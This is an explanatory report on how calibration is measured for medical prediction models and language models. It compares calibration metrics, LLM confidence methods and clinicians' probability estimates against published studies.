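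Medical researchers draw two versions of the diagram. One plots the stated probability of a disease against the share of patients who have it. The other plots the stated probability of the chosen answer against the share of choices that were right. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) describes this second version for systems that choose among several answers. The arithmetic is the same for both, but readers have to check which one a paper uses. The first version plots a 5% risk of cancer at 5%, while the second plots it at 95%, the probability of the chosen answer, "no cancer".

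### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance between the points and the diagonal. Larger groups count for more:

ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |success rate − average confidence|

For System B, the group of 80 answers has a gap of 0.0025 and the group of 20 has no gap, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.002. System A has a perfect score of 0, and System C scores 0.09. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, prefers the name "estimated calibration error" because researchers calculate the figure from a sample of cases. The survey also describes the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group, which can reveal a small group of badly overconfident answers that the average hides.

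ECE does not reward a system for being less confident when it is likely to be wrong, which is why System A scores better than System B. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that a wildly wrong prediction may have little effect on ECE. A mistake can even improve it. If System B had correctly diagnosed the one patient it got wrong at 99% confidence, its success rate in that group would be 100%, the gap from its stated confidence would grow to 0.01, and its ECE would worsen from 0.002 to 0.008.

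### The Brier score

The Brier score works on individual answers, so it doesn't need groups. For each answer, the researcher takes the difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and squares it. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − result)²

An answer given at 99% confidence adds 0.0001 (0.01²) to the total if it is right and 0.98 if it is wrong. At 55% confidence, it adds 0.20 if right and 0.30 if wrong. Averaged over 100 cases, System A scores 0.090, System B 0.059 and System C 0.098.

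Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, used a slightly different formula that adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome. With two outcomes, such as rain and no rain, his formula gives double the figure above, and some papers still use it. Brier scores from different groups of patients are also hard to compare. A model that gives every patient the average risk scores 0.25 if half of them have the disease, but 0.09 if only a tenth do, because outcomes in the second group are easier to predict.

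In 1973, Murphy showed that the score is made up of three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formula and a short proof:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = weighted average of (success rate of group − confidence of group)²
- resolution = weighted average of (success rate of group − overall success rate)²
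- uncertainty = overall success rate × (1 − overall success rate)

The weights are again the shares of answers in each group. Reliability measures miscalibration, much as ECE does, but with squared gaps, so despite its name a value of zero is best. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on how often the system is right.

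| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | 0.000005 | 0.0081 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0306 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.059 | 0.098 |

Most of System B's resolution comes from the 20 answers at 55% confidence. Their success rate is 35 percentage points below the overall 90%, which contributes 0.2 × 0.35² = 0.0245. The other 80 answers are 8.75 points above the overall rate and contribute 0.8 × 0.0875² = 0.0061. System A has no resolution because it puts every case in the same group. Both systems are almost perfectly calibrated, so System B's better score comes almost entirely from sorting its likely errors into a separate group.

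Another interpretation, from Siegert, is that reliability is the amount by which the Brier score would improve if someone replaced every stated confidence with the success rate that its group achieved. For System C, that means changing every 99% to 90%, which lowers the score from 0.098 to 0.090, the same as System A's.

Reliability can improve while resolution worsens in real systems too. Tang and Chen trained one medical image model in two ways, once to write its answer as text and once to give a probability to each option on a list, and compared the two versions on 2,795 decisions about findings on chest X-rays. The version that gave probabilities had far better reliability (0.001 against 0.129) but lower resolution (0.010 against 0.078). The comparison is a little unfair to the text version, because Tang and Chen had to reconstruct its probabilities from the probabilities of words. A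 system can also have low resolution because it makes few errors, since resolution can never exceed uncertainty, which is small when errors are rare.

### Why honest confidence gets the best score

Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters into "playing the system", by which he meant forecasting something other than what they expected in order to get a better mark. Suppose that a system has a probability p of being right on a certain kind of case and states a confidence of q. Its expected Brier score is:

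p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The stated confidence appears only in (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The system therefore gets its lowest expected score by stating the true probability. On System B's 20 difficult cases, where p is 0.55, stating 55% gives an expected score of 0.248, and stating 99% gives 0.441. Statisticians call a score proper if stating a false probability never improves the expected score, and strictly proper if it always worsens it.

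The logarithmic score, also known as log loss, is strictly proper as well:

log score = average of −ln(q) for right answers and −ln(1 − q) for wrong ones

The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Before averaging, a wrong answer adds at most 1 to the Brier total, but it adds 4.6 to the logarithmic total at 99% confidence, 6.9 at 99.9% and infinity at 100%. System A scores 0.325, System B 0.192 and System C 0.470, which makes System C 44% worse than System A, compared with 9% on the Brier score. The heavier penalty suits a setting where staff act on answers given with 99% confidence without checking them. But one mistake at 100% makes the whole average infinite, which is a practical problem for any system that rounds its confidence to whole percentages.

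Some scores that look reasonable are not proper. Suppose a researcher averages the absolute differences between confidence and result instead of the squared ones, with lower scores being better. If a system has a 55% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.495 when it states 55% confidence and 0.45 when it states 100%, so it scores better by overstating its confidence.

The success rate doesn't measure confidence, so a developer who chooses between models on success rate alone has no reason to prefer one that expresses uncertainty. If the test gives no marks for "I don't know", the developer even has a reason to avoid such a model, because a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than declining to answer.

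Scoring by success rate can also favour false probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Guidelines often set the threshold for advanced surgery at 10%, because missing a cancer is worse than operating unnecessarily. In a group of women whose true risk is 20%, a model that correctly estimates 20% classifies them all as high risk, and its success rate is 20% because only one in five has cancer. A model that wrongly estimates 5% classifies them all as low risk, and its success rate is 80% even though it misses every cancer.

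Van Calster and colleagues saw the same effect in data on 894 women. Correcting ADNEX's probabilities, which were too low, improved every strictly proper measure but reduced the share of women it classified correctly at the 10% threshold.

### Calibration intercept and slope

Researchers who develop risk formulas often fit a line to the data instead of sorting patients into groups. They convert probabilities to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), on which 50% is 0, 90% is about 2.2 and 99% about 4.6. Then they fit this equation:

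log odds of the outcome = a + b × log odds of the stated probability

Researchers find the calibration intercept by fixing b at 1 and estimating a. A perfect intercept is 0, and a negative one means the stated probabilities are too high on average. They find the calibration slope by letting b vary as well. A perfect slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low. A slope above 1 means they are too close to the average.

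For System B's confidence in its own answers, the intercept is −0.03 and the slope is 0.95. System C's intercept is −2.40, which is the log odds of 90% minus the log odds of 99%. Systems A and C have no slope because each states only one level of confidence, and fitting a line requires at least two. With so few errors, a single case can also change System B's slope substantially. If it had been right on 78 of the 80 high-confidence cases instead of 79, its slope would have been 0.79, and if it had been right on all 80, the fit would have produced no finite slope.

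ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, so the spread of its probabilities was about right, but its intercept was 0.81, so the probabilities were too low. They added up to about 353 expected malignant tumours among the 894 women, but the actual number was 434. With an intercept of 0.81, a patient whose stated risk is 10% has an actual risk of about 20%, and 10% is the threshold at which the decision about surgery changes.

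In their 2019 paper, Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease that had both kinds of error. The model was developed at 18 European and American centres, and researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its estimated risks were too high overall (an intercept of −1.04) and too extreme (a slope of 0.63). Correcting for the intercept alone would reduce a stated risk of 80% to about 59%. Van Calster and colleagues warn that an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 don't guarantee good calibration, because the calibration curve can bend above the diagonal in some places and below it in others while the straight line fitted to it stays close to the diagonal.

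### Why discrimination cannot replace calibration

Medical papers usually measure discrimination with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a system's stated confidence, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. System B has 90 right and 10 wrong answers, which make 900 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 711 pairs, the two are equal in 178, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 11. The AUROC is therefore (711 + 89) / 900 = 0.89.

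| Measure | Perfect value | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.090 | 0.059 | 0.098 |
| Logarithmic score | 0 | 0.325 | 0.192 | 0.470 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 0 | −0.03 | −2.40 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | none | 0.95 | none |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. Inflating System B's confidence as in the first section, from 99% to 99.9% and from 55% to 99%, leaves its AUROC at 0.89 but raises its ECE from 0.002 to 0.097 and its Brier score from 0.059 to 0.098, about the same as System C's. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91, but doctors who followed the 10% threshold would then advise even a woman at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

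### How the grouping changes the result

The way answers are grouped can change the ECE. Suppose a system states 81% confidence on 50 cases and is right on 45 of them, and states 89% on another 50 and is right on 40. With a single group for 80–90%, the average confidence and the success rate are both 85%, so the ECE is 0. With separate groups for 80–85% and 85–90%, both gaps are 9 points and the ECE is 0.09, as bad as System C's. *Calibrate* describes this cancelling of overconfidence and underconfidence within a group as common in practice.

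Narrower groups reduce the cancelling but contain fewer answers, so luck has a larger effect. If a system's 80% confidence is perfectly accurate, a group of ten answers at that confidence has only about a 30% chance of containing exactly eight right ones. On average, the group's success rate will differ from 80% by nearly 10 percentage points. ECE counts a difference in either direction as an error, so these chance differences add up instead of cancelling, and a small study can make a perfectly calibrated system look poorly calibrated. With 100 answers in the group, the average difference falls to about 3 points, and with 1,000 to about 1 point. Even System A, whose ECE of 0 comes from an invented table with exactly 90 right answers, would score about 0.024 on average in new samples of 100 patients.

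The ECE comes out too low when groups are wide and too high when they are small. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in experiments that the number of groups giving the least bias grew with the sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived mathematical limits on the bias and the number of groups that minimises it. But many papers follow a convention, such as the 15 groups of equal width that *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) traces to earlier work. In its own experiments, 15 groups were sometimes too few and made the error look smaller than it was.

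Researchers can also put the same number of answers in each group. This helps when most answers have a confidence above 90%, since equal-width groups would put nearly all of them together. Comparing an ECE of 0.05 from one paper with 0.08 from another therefore shows which system is better calibrated only if both studies used similar numbers of cases and grouped them in the same way. The Brier and logarithmic scores avoid the grouping problem, but it returns when the Brier score is split into its three parts. Siegert notes that these parts no longer add up exactly to the Brier score if the confidence values within a group differ.

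### Opposite errors in different patients

A system can be well calibrated across all its patients but badly calibrated for particular groups of them. Suppose 50 of System A's 100 patients are under 65, and it is right on 49 of them but on only 41 of the 50 older patients. It states 90% confidence every time and is right on 90 of the 100 cases, so its ECE is still 0. But it is overconfident by 8 points for the older patients and underconfident by 8 points for the younger ones. Grouping the answers by confidence can't expose this, because all 100 have the same confidence.

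The remedy is to draw a separate diagram for each kind of patient. Van Calster and colleagues did this for premenopausal and postmenopausal women. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* describes similar checks on MUST-Plus, a model used across the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, to see whether its calibration for particular groups of patients had changed since its introduction.

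With this approach, groups quickly become too small to measure a success rate. A study with 1,000 cases may include only a dozen women over 80 with kidney disease. Van Calster and colleagues call calibration for every combination of patient characteristics "utopic" and recommend against making it a goal. A hospital still has to decide which groups matter most, and a group that makes up 3% of its patients will barely affect any overall score.

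### Free-text answers

All these measures assume that somebody has marked each answer right or wrong. Marking is easy for a multiple-choice question but harder when a language model writes out a diagnosis in its own words. On the Boston team's published cases, o1-preview had a success rate of 52% under the strictest of the three marking rules, 78% under the middle one and 98% under the most generous. If it had stated an average confidence of 78%, it would have been overconfident by 26 points under the strictest rule and underconfident by 20 points under the most generous, while its average confidence would have matched its success rate under the middle one.

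A model may report its confidence that the correct diagnosis is anywhere on its list when researchers are marking only the first diagnosis. That number will be higher, so the model will look overconfident. To avoid this, researchers can fix the marking rule in advance and ask for the model's confidence in exactly what they will mark, such as "the probability that your first diagnosis is correct".

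Marking errors distort measured calibration most at high confidence. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time when it states 99% confidence, but the markers reject one in 20 of its correct answers because the wording is unfamiliar. The measured success rate will be about 94%, and the system will appear to make about six times as many errors as its confidence implies. Each wrongly rejected answer also adds 4.6, instead of 0.01, to the total used to calculate the logarithmic score. If the marker is a language model that shares the system's mistakes, it can accept some confident errors and make the system look better calibrated than it is.

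Free-text answers also make it harder to calculate confidence from repeated runs. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* put each question to a model 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days between runs to produce some variation. The questions were multiple-choice, so a program could count matching answers. With written diagnoses, a person or another model has to decide which wordings mean the same thing. A stricter rule for matching gives a lower confidence figure, whether or not the diagnosis is right.

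### What clinical statisticians recommend

In 2019, Van Calster and colleagues argued that researchers should assess calibration whenever they test a risk model, and should stop neglecting it immediately. Systematic reviews had found that studies reported discrimination far more often than calibration. The problem seems to have persisted. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* reports that reviews of machine-learning models across medicine have repeatedly found calibration to be the measure researchers most often leave out, even when they claim to have tested the model on outside data.

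The group's later guidance, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), compares 32 measures and recommends that every study report four things: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness that weighs missed disease against unnecessary treatment, and a graph of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease. ECE isn't on the list. The preprint explains that a single summary number can't show whether a model overestimates some risks and underestimates others, which is easy to see on a plot.

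The same statisticians advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, an older check that produces a p-value. A small study may find no significant miscalibration just because it is small, and a very large one may find a significant error too slight to matter. They also reject the idea that good discrimination and calibration are enough to justify using a model, since neither measure accounts for the harm that each kind of mistake causes.

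Van Calster and colleagues' recommendations are for models that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. A language model can name any of thousands of diagnoses, but whether its answer is right is a yes-or-no outcome, so researchers can apply the same methods to its stated confidence. Getting enough cases is a bigger obstacle. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. For confidence in a diagnosis, that would mean 200 right answers and 200 wrong ones. At MIRA's success rate of about 88%, getting 200 wrong answers would take more than 1,600 cases, and its developers tested it on 574.

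## How often AI systems and clinicians are right when they say they are sure

Researchers usually test a language model's calibration on multiple-choice exam questions, because a program can mark thousands of answers and experts don't have to agree on each one. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the American medical licensing exam. When GPT-4o stated a confidence above 92%, it was right 95% of the time. GPT-3.5, an older model, stated a confidence above 98% on more than nine questions in ten, but was right on 61% of those. The evidence on clinicians is less direct, but it doesn't show that they are well calibrated either.

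### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

The easiest way to get a model to state its confidence is to ask for a number. This works with any model, even through an ordinary chat window, and takes at most one extra request. Researchers ask in different ways. Bentegeac and colleagues asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same reply. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) sent each answer back to the model and asked for a rating in a second reply. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) asked for a percentage for each of four options, adding up to 100%.

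The way a model is asked for its confidence may affect the figure it gives. In the licensing exam test, GPT-4o typically stated a confidence of 90% or more and answered 89% of the questions correctly. In the test by Omar and colleagues, it was underconfident, with 74% of its answers correct but an average confidence of 63%. The two tests used different questions, which could explain part of the difference, but having to divide 100 points among four options also leaves a model with fewer points for its first choice.

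Another way is to read the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. Just before it names an option, it computes a probability for each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. If the letter C gets 0.7 and B gets 0.2, the token probability of answer C is 70%. Reading these numbers takes almost no extra computation, but the model's developer has to make them available. Bentegeac and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because their developers did not provide token probabilities at the time of the study, in 2024.

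Token probabilities are easiest to interpret when the answer is a single letter. In a written diagnosis, the model splits its probability between different wordings of the same disease. The probabilities may also be harder to interpret when a model reasons in writing before it chooses an option, because the probability of the final letter could mostly reflect the conclusion it has just written.

The remaining method is sampling, in which researchers ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. It works without access to the model's probabilities, but the model's output needs some randomness, or nearly all the answers would be the same. Sampling is also slow and expensive. In the ultrasound study from the first section, Han and colleagues found that GPT-5 took an average of 71 seconds to give one answer and 29 minutes to give 20, which also used 20 times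 as many tokens. A hospital could shorten the wait by sending all 20 requests at once, but it would still pay for all of them. About ten runs per case seemed to be enough in that study.

Sampling measures how consistent a model is, and a model can be consistently wrong. GPT-4o's 20 answers to an ultrasound case usually agreed, but the most common answer was right in only 44 of the 94 cases. Han and colleagues therefore also tried a combined score, which multiplies the share of runs that chose an answer by the average confidence those runs stated. If 12 of 20 runs choose answer A with an average confidence of 80%, A scores 0.6 × 80% = 48%.

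The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of each method on the ultrasound cases, where 0 is perfect.

| Model | First answers right | Stated confidence | Agreement of 20 runs | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 74% | 0.208 | 0.168 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.176 | 0.206 | 0.098 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 0.340 | 0.304 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.468 | 0.413 | 0.356 |

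The combined score has the lowest error for every model, partly because it is the product of two percentages and so can't be higher than either of them. That helps with an overconfident model but would make an underconfident one worse. Han and colleagues devised the score after they had the data, and they recommend testing it on other cases.

Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did for Gemini-3-Pro, but slightly worse for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a discrimination of 0.67 against 0.71. For GPT-4o, neither was much better than chance.

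### Stated confidence on exam questions

Boie and colleagues took 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a large collection of Indian medical exam questions, and gave all 2,000 to six models.

| Model | Success rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
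| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest success rate but came fifth for calibration because it was overconfident. Someone choosing between models by success rate would therefore have picked it over Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose stated confidence was more reliable.

Calibration differed more between specialties than between models. The average ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. But each figure is based on only 100 questions per model, and small samples tend to inflate ECE. A perfectly calibrated model that stated 95% on 50 questions, 90% on 30 and 80% on 20 would have an average ECE of about 0.04 by chance alone. The models may therefore have been close to perfectly calibrated on the skin questions, but 0.141 is much too high to be due to chance.

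Boie and colleagues write that an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong recommendation in every ten decisions. That is correct for a model whose stated confidence is 100% and which is right 90% of the time. But a model with the same accuracy and a stated confidence of 80% also has an ECE of 0.10, and its confidence is too low, not too high.

Omar and colleagues tested 12 older models on 1,965 questions. These were 655 exam questions in five specialties, each asked in its original wording and in two paraphrases, so the sample is less varied than 1,965 separate questions would be. The models' average confidence was 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. The table lists five of the 12 models.

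| Model | Success rate | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| Gemini | 59.1% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8% | 58.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

Seven of the 12 models were overconfident, with an average confidence well above their success rate, and four, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were underconfident. The twelfth, Qwen2-72B, is a real example of System A from the first section. Its average confidence of 57.7% almost exactly matched its success rate, but its confidence was only about two points lower on wrong answers than on right ones, so a clinic could hardly have used it to find the wrong answers. No model's confidence differed by more than six points between right and wrong answers.

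Omar and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's size and this gap, but size did seem to matter for average confidence. The smaller Qwen2-7B was right less often than Qwen2-72B and was overconfident by about 30 points. The two sizes of Llama 3 differed in the same way. In the study by Boie and colleagues, the full GPT-5 was better calibrated than its two smaller versions.

A model can state high confidence in wrong answers even when its average confidence is reasonable. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) had three models answer simulated patients' questions about 200 radiology reports and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers found clinically significant errors in 131 answers. Grok had rated its confidence at 8 or more in 100% of its answers with such errors, GPT-4o mini in 94% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 62%.

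The figures are better evidence about discrimination, which is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, than about calibration, although the paper calls the problem a calibration deficit. About 95% of Grok's answers were fully accurate, so a confidence of 9 out of 10 would have been about right on average. But the same 9 on every answer would not have helped a patient tell which ones to doubt. Another language model marked most of the answers, although it agreed with specialists on about 90% of a sample of 1,200.

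### What token probabilities reveal

In the licensing exam study, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did. The table gives the discrimination scores of both measures for five of the nine models. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
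| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |

Bentegeac and colleagues found that the best threshold for separating GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones was a token probability very close to 100%. About 72% of its answers were above this threshold, and 98% of those were right, compared with 66% of the rest. Stated confidence separated them less well, with 95% right above its best threshold and 79% right below it. Both results slightly overstate how well the thresholds work, because the researchers chose them using the same questions they tested them on.

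Token probabilities were less good as estimates of the chance that an answer was right. For Gemma 2-9b, a small model, their Brier score was 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 from attaching 50% to every answer. GPT-4o scored well, with 0.09 for token probability and 0.10 for stated confidence, but mostly because its success rate was high. Attaching 89% to every answer would also have scored about 0.10, so GPT-4o's stated confidence did no better on this measure than a constant.

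Good discrimination between right and wrong answers on one exam doesn't guarantee it on another. On questions from mainland China, the discrimination of Phi-3-Mini's token probabilities fell from 0.71 to 0.56, close to chance. A hospital that relied on these probabilities would have to test them in its own language and on its own kinds of cases.

### The same models on harder cases

Three models appear in both the exam study by Boie and colleagues and the ultrasound study by Han and colleagues, and all three were much more overconfident on the ultrasound cases.

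| Model | Exam questions right | ECE | Ultrasound cases right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 48.9% | 0.340 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 67.0% | 0.176 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 43.6% | 0.468 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best calibrated of the six models on exam questions, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was more than five times as large on ultrasound cases. The studies worded their requests differently, and the ultrasound estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 94 cases. Even so, the lower end of its 95% interval (0.24 to 0.44) is four times the exam figure.

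The most likely explanation is that the models' success rates fell by 24 to 42 percentage points while their stated confidence fell much less. GPT-4o's ultrasound figures imply that its stated confidence averaged up to about 90%, although it was right on fewer than half of the cases. A model that always states 90% confidence will look well calibrated on an exam where it is right 90% of the time. Its calibration result then reflects the difficulty of the questions as much as the quality of its confidence.

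A newer model's calibration error can fall just because the model is right more often. When a model states 90% and its success rate rises from 44% to 67%, its overconfidence falls from 46 points to 23, even if its confidence is just as uninformative as before. GPT-5 had about half of GPT-4o's calibration error on the exam questions and well under half on the ultrasound cases, but researchers also have to look at discrimination to find out whether newer models' stated confidence better distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. On the ultrasound cases, discrimination improved from 0.60 for GPT-4o's stated confidence to 0.72 for GPT-5's, although with 94 cases the confidence intervals overlap.

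All of these models are fairly old. Those in the studies by Omar, Bentegeac and their colleagues date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and Han and colleagues used the November 2025 version of Gemini-3-Pro. Dolphin and Knowles included the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 in their test on skin photographs, but left out the most expensive models from the same companies. The companies' latest models may well be better calibrated, but none of these studies can show whether they are.

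### Why models are overconfident

The most common explanation is that exams and training both reward guessing. A test that gives no marks for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" favours a model that always answers. If a wrong answer instead lost three marks and a right one earned one, answering would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right, p, was above 75%, because p − 3(1 − p) is positive only when p is greater than 0.75.

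This explains why a model answers when it should decline. It doesn't fully explain why the model then states 95% confidence, since most exams don't score stated confidence. Later training may contribute, because a model will learn to sound assured if the people or programs rating its answers prefer assured ones. Boie and colleagues suggest that each company's training affects how its models turn uncertainty into a number, but they didn't test this.

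GPT-3.5's stated confidence was almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but its token probabilities had a discrimination of 0.70. The model's calculations therefore contain some information about likely errors that doesn't affect the confidence it states. The models' stated numbers were nearly all multiples of five above 80, which looks more like a habit of phrasing than the result of an estimate.

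The amount of training text on a subject could also matter. Omar and colleagues suggest that a model may state more confidence about frequently discussed topics, whether or not its answers are right. Boie and colleagues suggest that skin disease is well represented in training data and has clear right answers, while questions in preventive medicine may have debatable ones. If the exam's official answer is doubtful, some of the measured overconfidence is due to the exam. Boie and colleagues didn't control for question difficulty, so the difference between specialties could also arise because the models are overconfident on hard questions.

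### How clinicians estimate probabilities

*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 553 American primary care practitioners in 2018 and 2019. Just over half were residents (doctors still in specialist training), 202 were fully trained physicians, and the rest were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The participants read four short cases and estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel worked out the correct ranges from published research.

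One case was a 35-year-old smoker with a fever of 38.9°C, a productive cough and reduced breath sounds on one side. The practitioners' median estimate of her chance of pneumonia was 80%, while the panel's range was 25% to 42%. After a positive X-ray, the median rose to 95%, while the panel's range was 46% to 65%. Practitioners who give 95% here are in effect stating 95% confidence in a diagnosis that would be right about half to two-thirds of the time.

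The practitioners' median estimates were above the panel's range in all four cases, before and after the tests. But overestimating the chance of a disease can reflect underconfidence that the patient doesn't have it. For a healthy 45-year-old woman at a routine visit, the median estimate of the chance of breast cancer was 5%, or 95% confidence that she didn't have it. The true figure is about 99.7%, so the practitioners were slightly underconfident in the right answer.

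Morgan and colleagues separated two possible mistakes, starting with the wrong probability and giving a test too much weight. They did this with the likelihood ratio, the number by which a test result multiplies the odds of disease:

odds = probability / (1 − probability)

likelihood ratio = odds after the test / odds before the test

According to the panel, a positive mammogram multiplies the odds of breast cancer by 13 to 33, which should raise a starting estimate of 5% to between 41% and 63%. The practitioners' median estimate after a positive result was 50%, so a wrong starting estimate is enough to explain the error, although the median multiplier implied by individuals' estimates was somewhat too high, at 44. With the exercise stress test for heart disease, the main error was overestimating how much a positive result raises the odds. It should roughly double them, taking a probability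 of 10% to about 20%, but the median estimate after the test was 70%.

Practitioners' answers to a purely numerical question confirmed that many misunderstand what a positive result means. The question described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but wrongly gives a positive result in 5% of healthy people. The median answer for the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease was 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people, one true positive result would come with about 50 false ones.

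These results are limited because the reference standard was the panel's interpretation of the literature, not real patients' outcomes. Many doctors may find the panel's range for the smoker with pneumonia symptoms low. In another case, a man had foul-smelling urine but no pain, and the panel put the chance of a urinary tract infection after a positive culture at no more than 8.3%, because bacteria without symptoms do not count as an infection. Some practitioners may have estimated the chance that he had bacteria instead. But misreading one question can't explain the overestimates in all four cases, and *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* found that 414 doctors in Istanbul also overestimated the probability in all six scenarios they read.

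Doctors may also confuse how likely a disease is with how important it is not to miss it. After a negative X-ray, 72.5% of the American practitioners would still have given the woman antibiotics. Someone who thinks untreated pneumonia is dangerous could defend treating her at a 15% probability of pneumonia, but the practitioners' median estimate was 50%. An inflated estimate makes treatment look more justified than it is and hides the judgement about harm that may be the real reason for treating.

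### Giving models and clinicians the same questions

Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview the same cases, 100 times each. Their preprint compares the model's median estimates with those of the surveyed practitioners and GPT-4, which had answered each question 100 times in an earlier study.

| Case | Evidence | Clinicians | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before X-ray | 25–42% | 80% | 72% | 70% |
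| After positive X-ray | 46–65% | 95% | 95% | 94.9% |
| After negative X-ray | 10–19% | 50% | 25% | 28.5% |
| Breast cancer, before mammogram | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| After positive mammogram | 3–9% | 50% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| After negative mammogram | under 0.05% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Heart disease, before stress test | 1–4.4% | 10% | 2.5% | 5% |
| After positive stress test | 2–11% | 70% | 68.7% | 10.9% |
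| After negative stress test | 0.4–2.5% | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Urinary infection, before culture | 0–1% | 20% | 25.6% | 15% |
| After positive culture | 0–8.3% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| After negative culture | 0–0.1% | 5% | 5% | 1% |

The clinicians' median estimate is above the evidence range in all 12 rows. GPT-4's median is inside the range in two rows and o1-preview's in three. The models' largest advantage is on breast cancer, where screening statistics are widely published and the clinicians' estimate is far too high. On pneumonia after a positive X-ray, the clinicians and both models give nearly the same wrong answer. On urinary infection after a positive culture, the models are further from the evidence than the clinicians. Models are trained partly on what doctors write, so they may have learned some of the same errors.

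In the journal version, Brodeur and colleagues add that the clinicians' estimates varied much more than the models'. After the positive urine culture, the middle half of the clinicians' answers ranged from 30% to 95%, and the middle half of GPT-4's ranged from 90% to 95%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the human answers came from 553 people and GPT-4's came from one model answering 100 times. A single clinician answering 100 times would presumably also vary less than the group did. GPT-4's consistency also doesn't show that it was accurate, since its answers were more than 80 points too high.

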